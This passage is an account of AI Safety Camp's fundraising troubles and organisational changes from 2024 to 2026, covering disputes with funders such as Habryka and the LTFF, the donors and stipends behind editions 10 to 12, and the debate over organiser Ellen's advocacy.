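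Kwa's last concern was Ellen's judgement. He was 90% sure that Landry's work on uncontrollability was worthless, and he worried that an organiser who promoted it could not tell good research from bad, particularly at a camp with so many conceptual projects. Bushnaq answered that Ellen had been posting similar material during edition 6 and the program had still been excellent. Linsefors pointed out that she accepted or rejected most projects herself. Ellen regretted sharing some of the writings before they were clear enough, but did not regret the argument itself.

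Peter Barnett, who had taken part in 2021, thought the camp was probably good overall but worried about the projects to restrict AI development. He said three of the four seemed to be about advocacy or politics, which could make people in AI safety look careless, and that newcomers might not realise how unusual the views behind them were. He would have preferred teams to study a policy before campaigning for it. Ellen replied that he had kept each project narrow. He considered the plan for messages to Congress borderline, and had allowed it on condition that its lead recruited people who knew policy communication. That condition was a good safeguard for that project, but it does not address Barnett's worry about newcomers.

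### Why Habryka had recommended against a grant

Kwa was guessing at the funders' reasons, but Habryka had assessed the camp himself for the LTFF, apparently before edition 8. He looked directly at the research leads and their teams, and found almost none of the people or research directions exciting. He considered funding only the teams that excited him, but there were so few that he recommended against any grant.

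Habryka still felt good about the LTFF's earlier grants to the camp. But the leads seemed markedly worse to him than in past years, and the new format made the camp depend on them more, so he did not want to rely on its record as Arb had done. His view is compatible with Arb's results, which describe editions he also thought well of. He and Arb differ over whether those results are a useful guide to later editions.

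Bushnaq had glanced at the projects for edition 9 and found them no worse on average than those in his own edition, which surprised him because established mentors had proposed the earlier ones. Linsefors answered Habryka a year later, in the comments on Ellen's next fundraiser. She called his view one person's opinion and said that people in AI safety are often unexcited by most of the work others in the field do. The camp had always covered a wide range of directions, so she suspected that the new format had led him to judge it project by project. His change of mind had also coincided with a sharp fall in funding for the whole field. She expected other evaluators to disagree with him about which projects were good. A funder could have tested this by asking several people to rate the same list separately.

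Ellen named Habryka as the main evaluator for both the LTFF and SFF, so Habryka's scepticism alone was enough to put most of the camp's remaining institutional money in doubt. Bushnaq thought the funders were generally not very competent and did not take their refusals as strong evidence against a project. Giving the refusals less weight seems right when they come largely from the same person, though Habryka had examined the projects in detail, which most of the camp's defenders had not.

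### Open Philanthropy

Several readers wondered why the camp did not simply ask Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. Ellen thought it very unlikely to give money, and explained why in the comments on the funding case:

- None of its grant programs suited the camp. They supported individuals early in their careers, university courses, and programs that select highly talented young people. In early 2023 the camp had asked it to replace the frozen FTX money, and it had refused.
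- It had not approached the camp about a grant outside those programs. Ellen had heard that another organisation had to choose research topics that its staff liked in order to get funding, and he and Linsefors were not willing to do that.
- He had publicly criticised it for supporting AI companies. He stood by the criticism, but admitted that he had been "quite in your face" about it.

Linsefors nevertheless began preparing an application to one of its open calls.

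This account comes mostly from one side. The head of the Open Philanthropy team responsible for such programs later confirmed that it had evaluated the camp and decided not to fund it. The team head said the organisers' involvement in Stop AI protests had played no part, but did not give the actual reasons or mention Ellen's criticism. However, AI Safety Camp lists a $200,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for one of the camp's past projects, the edition 8 project on policy for high-risk AI.

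### The donors who paid for edition 10

The organisers asked Manifund for two extra weeks to keep the fundraiser from being cancelled. Donations then passed the threshold and eventually reached about $65,500. Austin Chen, who approved the project for Manifund, noted that the money had come from many members of the effective altruism community instead of one established funder. He had not evaluated the camp in depth, but he found its case compelling, and a few people he trusted had vouched for the organisers.

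Other private donors gave $7,500. SFF gave $30,000 in speculation grants, small grants it makes before its main round ends, but no main grant. According to AI Safety Camp, one piece of feedback came from "a big believer in this project", and the general explanation was that about a hundred projects had overwhelmed SFF while money was getting tighter.

The Manifund donations alone covered the $58,000 version of the budget. In April 2024, AI Safety Camp confirmed that it would hold a tenth edition, that it had just enough money to pay Linsefors and Ellen, and that applications for research leads would open in September.

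## New organisers, a second appeal and partial recovery, 2025–2026

Donors in early 2024 had funded a small tenth edition with two organisers, but it grew into a large one with three. In August 2024, Linsefors, Ellen and Kralisch asked for project proposals in *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp (Virtual Edition, 2025)* (2024), and the teams worked from January to April 2025. The new organiser, Robert Kralisch, is an independent alignment researcher whom the LTFF had once funded. He has worked on the theory that language models simulate whatever could have produced their text, and on AI designs that people could interpret more easily. He took over conceptual and technical projects from Linsefors.

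### Edition 10 and what it cost

Ellen counted 405 applications for 32 projects, 65% more than the year before. Linsefors counted 420, of which the research leads accepted 192, or 46%. They had accepted 65% of applications for edition 9, so the camp was becoming harder to get into even as it grew.

The organisers offered stipends only to research leads, who could claim $1,500, and to team members in low-income countries. Forty-two of those team members received $1,000 each. The organisers turned down 81 other requests.

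AI Safety Camp reported spending $189,000: $110,000 on salaries for the three organisers, $76,000 on stipends, $2,000 on reimbursing teams and $1,000 on software. That is just under $1,000 for each team member accepted, towards the lower end of Linsefors's earlier estimate of $600 to $3,000. The previous year's donations and speculation grants totalled only $103,000. The other $86,000 presumably came from the funds Ellen said he had found in 2024.

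### Linsefors's departure and her theory of change

Linsefors stopped organising after edition 10. She wrote that she was tired of it, and that she loses inspiration after running the same event a couple of times and finds it draining to continue. She called this "very normal behaviour for me" and said nothing was wrong with the camp. She stayed on as an adviser and went back to research.

Before Linsefors left, someone pointed out in a private discussion about fundraising that the organisers had never made clear how the camp was supposed to do good. She gave her own answer in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* (2025), and warned that the other organisers might have different priorities.

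She put learning by doing first. People can read about AI safety on their own, but many need company to start a project, and some of what they need to know can only be learned by trying. An experienced mentor speeds this up, but she argued that mentors cannot be essential, because otherwise nobody could have started the field. She also thought senior people in AI safety have less know-how to pass on than senior physicists do.

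The next benefit was meeting collaborators. Moving online had weakened this, since most participants are too busy to talk to other teams. But over three months on a shared project, people learn whether they work well together, which they do not at a conference. The camp also helps leads who have an idea but no contacts, because a joint list of projects attracts far more applicants than any one lead could alone. Her favourite example was AI Standards Lab, which grew out of an edition 8 project. Ariel Gil, who works there, guessed that without the camp he would have taken at least a year longer to find a full-time job in the field.

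Linsefors ranked the projects' direct results third, because three months of part-time work is short and teams spend some of it getting to know each other. She still required every plan to aim at a real result, partly because people learn more that way.

She put testing whether the work suits someone fourth and said she rarely thinks about it, whereas Steiner had put it first. In his view, the camp succeeds even when someone tries alignment research and gives it up, but she would consider most of the benefit wasted.

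### The appeal for edition 11

Ellen began raising money for the next edition before edition 10 started. He offered donors four funding levels, and the salary figures for the two lowest include a $21,000 surplus from earlier camps.

| Amount raised | Projects | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10 | No official edition; $18,000 each for Ellen and Kralisch to keep supporting projects |
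| $40,000 | 25 | A full edition; $30,500 each for the two of them |
| $70,000 | 35 | A third organiser |
| $300,000 | 40 | Stipends |

Going from 25 projects to 35 would cost $30,000, and going from 35 to 40 would cost another $230,000. Ellen argued that the last step was worth funding because stipends keep people committed and spare them from taking side jobs.

He also argued for keeping the camp running even if the field had enough trainees for now. Institutions were becoming more aware of AI risk, he said, and might soon pay for many more positions. If the organisers had taken other jobs by then, somebody would have to rebuild the program from scratch, which would cost more than keeping it going.

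On 21 January 2025, the organisers announced that they had raised $6,000 and that the fundraiser would fail unless it reached $15,000 by 1 February. It eventually raised $45,115, just enough for the second level. Bushnaq gave $5,500 of the total. Ellen and Kralisch then accepted 29 projects instead of the promised 25, without a third organiser. Edition 11 ran from January to April 2026.

Ellen opened the appeal with praise from Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has evaluated applications for SFF. The quotation is accurate but leaves out the context. It comes from a section of *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024) on talent funnels, meaning programs that bring new people into the field. Mowshowitz began the section by saying he was "widely skeptical" of giving them priority. He doubted that a shortage of talent was the problem, except in leadership and management, because so many good organisations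 already lacked money. He wrote that the camp was, by all accounts, "the gold standard for this type of thing", and that he would start there if he backed anything in the section.

A year later, in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) was less sceptical of talent funnels but still thought they got more money than was ideal. He repeated his praise of the camp word for word and still listed Linsefors among its leaders, so the newer date the camp now puts on the quotation does not seem to reflect a new evaluation. He added that money for talent funnels would be useful where they take care not to supply the AI companies with staff, which suits the camp, since its organisers warn people about jobs at OpenAI.

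### The dispute over Ellen's leadership

The January announcement reopened the argument over the camp, and this time much of it was about Ellen. In 2024, Habryka had attributed his refusal to the quality of the research leads and their projects. He now said his main reason was Ellen's arguments and Ellen's reaction to criticism of them. He considered the aim of stopping AI reasonable, and said that without his concerns about Ellen he might have filled the funding gap himself. His best guess was that it would be slightly good for the camp to close, and he hoped someone else would start something similar.

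Habryka also thought that Ellen put people off. In at least three or four conversations, he had heard people express substantial hesitations about the camp because of Ellen, and he would advise against taking part for the same reason. People close to the camp had told him that it had got worse. He thought its last few editions had been negative on balance, though he was not very confident of this.

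Linsefors doubted that many people were staying away. She did not see how Ellen's views could have lowered the quality of the projects, since he had accepted none that she would have rejected and the organisers largely leave project leads alone afterwards. The reports gave Bushnaq "serious pause", and he asked Habryka to share details, in private if necessary, because they might change his decision to donate. But he had heard nothing of the kind himself, and the recent camps still looked very good to him.

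Applications had just risen by 65%, so if Ellen was driving people away, others were more than replacing them. But Habryka was talking about well-informed people he knew, and the strongest candidates could have been staying away even as the total rose.

Linsefors also defended Ellen as the person who had kept the camp going while other organisers came and went. She estimated that without someone committed for the long term, the camp would have about a 50% chance each year of ending for lack of a team. She was too restless to be that person, and it was too early to say whether Kralisch could be. Ellen had also done nearly all the fundraising. Linsefors no longer wrote grant applications after several bad experiences, and she was grateful that Ellen had hired her when grantmakers did not want to fund her.

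Ellen asked Habryka whether the problem was Ellen's public criticism of generative AI, the intensity of his messages, or his argument that AGI cannot be controlled. Ellen thought people should discuss their disagreements with someone before judging them, especially if those judging have authority in the community, because others will take their word for it. He had several times noticed people with unpopular ideas being sidelined on the forum. Habryka answered that messaging had nothing to do with it, and that if the feedback Ellen had already received was not enough to justify a judgement, nobody could ever be judged.

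Habryka did not give an example, and readers who had not followed those earlier exchanges had reason to want one. Bushnaq's experience partly supports Habryka, because Bushnaq had also failed to get his objection across and given up. But Bushnaq came away liking and respecting Ellen, and he kept funding the camp.

The activism itself made other people reluctant to donate. One past participant would not give because of Ellen's campaigns against AI art and for stopping AI, which the participant thought would probably do more harm than the technical research did good. Austin Chen, who had approved the previous fundraiser for Manifund, gave $1,000 but did not give more, partly because of the stop/pause agenda. He was also puzzled that other donors were not keener, and unsure what to make of Linsefors's departure. He wondered whether organisers were leaving because there was too little money,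 and donors were staying away because there were too few organisers.

Ellen replied that the camp hosted about five times as many other projects as Stop/Pause ones. He said its income had always been erratic, which had affected quality. He thought the weakest editions were the third, when he was burned out, and the fourth, which the pandemic forced online at short notice. Both had very small budgets. Bushnaq told Chen that the usual funders had been sceptical since before the first edition, when most people considered training programs for AI safety unnecessary. He thought the funders had been wrong in the same direction ever since, and he was inclined to ignore them.

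### Other reasons donors held back

A participant in edition 9 who had founded effective altruism and AI safety groups in Hungary also tried to work out why a camp that almost everyone liked could not raise money. He thought its record was excellent and blamed how the organisers ran and presented the camp.

He first criticised the joint budget, saying that many people would fund technical research but not advocacy, or the reverse. He wanted the organisers to raise money for each separately. He added that leading a project might be risky for a government employee if the same camp hosted grassroots campaigns for a pause. Ellen did not want the organisers to split into factions that raised their own money, or to be paid differently. He saw little sense in tying salaries to areas, because each organiser spent at least half their time on work for the whole program.

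The critic found Ellen competent and thoughtful, but believed that his public positions made it hard for grantmakers, especially Open Philanthropy, to be associated with him. Open Philanthropy denied that the Stop AI protests had mattered, which is evidence against that belief. The critic suggested that Ellen could lead the advocacy projects alone, perhaps in a separate organisation.

He also considered stipends unnecessary, because SPAR, another part-time research program, and some earlier editions of the camp had done well without them. He thought living in a low-income country was a poor test of need, since a student in Cambridge might be struggling to buy food. Ellen agreed that the online camp could run without stipends, but thought most of the 42 recipients could use the money to concentrate on their projects.

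His last main complaint was the low bar for project leads. A few great successes could make up for many failures, but weak projects make a program less prestigious, which keeps the best potential leads away. Linsefors had already defended the low bar as deliberate. She said the funders had particular tastes that did not represent what most people considered good work.

The organisers later partly followed this advice. They had previously let large donors choose what to fund, but in their next campaign they advertised the option to anyone who gave at least $5,000. Two of the first three donors reserved their money for Stop/Pause projects, so Ellen's area evidently attracted some donors as well as deterring others.

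### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's award

The largest sum came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the camp was to receive $90,000 outright, including a $20,000 speculation grant, and a matching pledge of $110,000, for a total of $200,000. The outright part was twice what the public appeal had raised.

That round had twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders. Each estimated how much good each applicant would do with additional money, and Tallinn decided how much to defer to each recommender. Six recommenders were in the Main Track, three in the Fairness Track and three in the Freedom Track. The camp's $200,000 came entirely from the Freedom Track.

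The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) describes a free society as one where people can pursue their own goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. It describes a fair society as one where morally arbitrary facts do not determine people's chances in life if this can be avoided. SFF set up a special track for each value in 2024 because each tends to have its champions on one side of politics and can lose out when a mixed panel looks for consensus. Recommenders in all three tracks can fund any eligible applicant.

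SFF noted that recommenders had crossed the boundaries between tracks so often that the distinctions meant less. The Freedom Track gave out about $14 million, although SFF had expected $2–4 million, and supplied nearly all of the $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation. The camp's funding track is therefore weak evidence that SFF saw it mainly as a project about freedom. However, the lack of Main Track money does show that support for the camp was narrow.

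The pledge was harder to collect because SFF would only match, dollar for dollar, what other donors gave by 31 March 2026. Applicants chose their own matching rate, and those who accepted a pledge got a boost in the evaluation. To claim all $110,000, the camp had to raise about as much as its two previous Manifund campaigns combined.

### Edition 12 and the end of the LTFF

In late January 2026, AI Safety Camp's next campaign had no offers on Manifund. Its minimum was $20,000 and its goal was $90,000, the amount left in the matching pledge. The organisers later put the remainder at $50,000, so donors had by then given about $60,000 that qualified for matching. The final total is unclear.

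AI Safety Camp said up to $126,000 would cover the basic costs of edition 12, including salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. Another $54,000 would let the organisers plan further ahead and look for a third colleague. These amounts probably include the matching money, since they add up to $180,000, which is twice $90,000. AI Safety Camp did not mention stipends at either funding level. Ellen and Kralisch, who were still the organisers, wanted more projects on slowing down AI development and a stricter check of each proposal's assumptions.

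In August 2026, the LTFF, one of the camp's old funders, announced that it was closing. Caleb Parikh, who led it, explained in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that its managers had other valuable work to do and that full-time grantmaking leaves little time to develop a deep understanding of any area. Many of the grants that excited him most had also been legally awkward for the fund's parent organisation. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that Habryka had started. The other $0.9 million or so would seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

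The closure costs the camp little directly, because its publicly recorded LTFF grants date from 2019 to 2021. It may even help, since a new team now makes the decisions. But the successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, mainly pays for new work. It typically grants $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals, new organisations, and existing organisations with a new project. That makes it a very good fit for teams that want to continue after the camp, but an awkward one for the camp itself, a yearly program in its ninth year. Lundin (2026) also argues in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that the field has plenty of ways to train people but too few ways to start organisations. The camp would therefore do better to apply as an incubator than as a training program.

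Lightcone Commons is another possible source of funding. It uses SFF's method of letting each donor choose which evaluators to trust, so the camp could receive money through it despite Habryka's doubts, even though the platform is his. Its first round was expected to distribute $15–25 million, with Tallinn among the donors.

Lundin expects the field to receive far more money as people who have grown rich from AI begin to donate. Ellen wanted to keep the camp alive for that situation, but it is uncertain whether the camp is still running. Applications to join a team closed in mid- or late November for editions 10 and 11, which started in January. As of early December 2026, the camp does not appear to have opened applications for edition 12, nor has it announced that it is closing.
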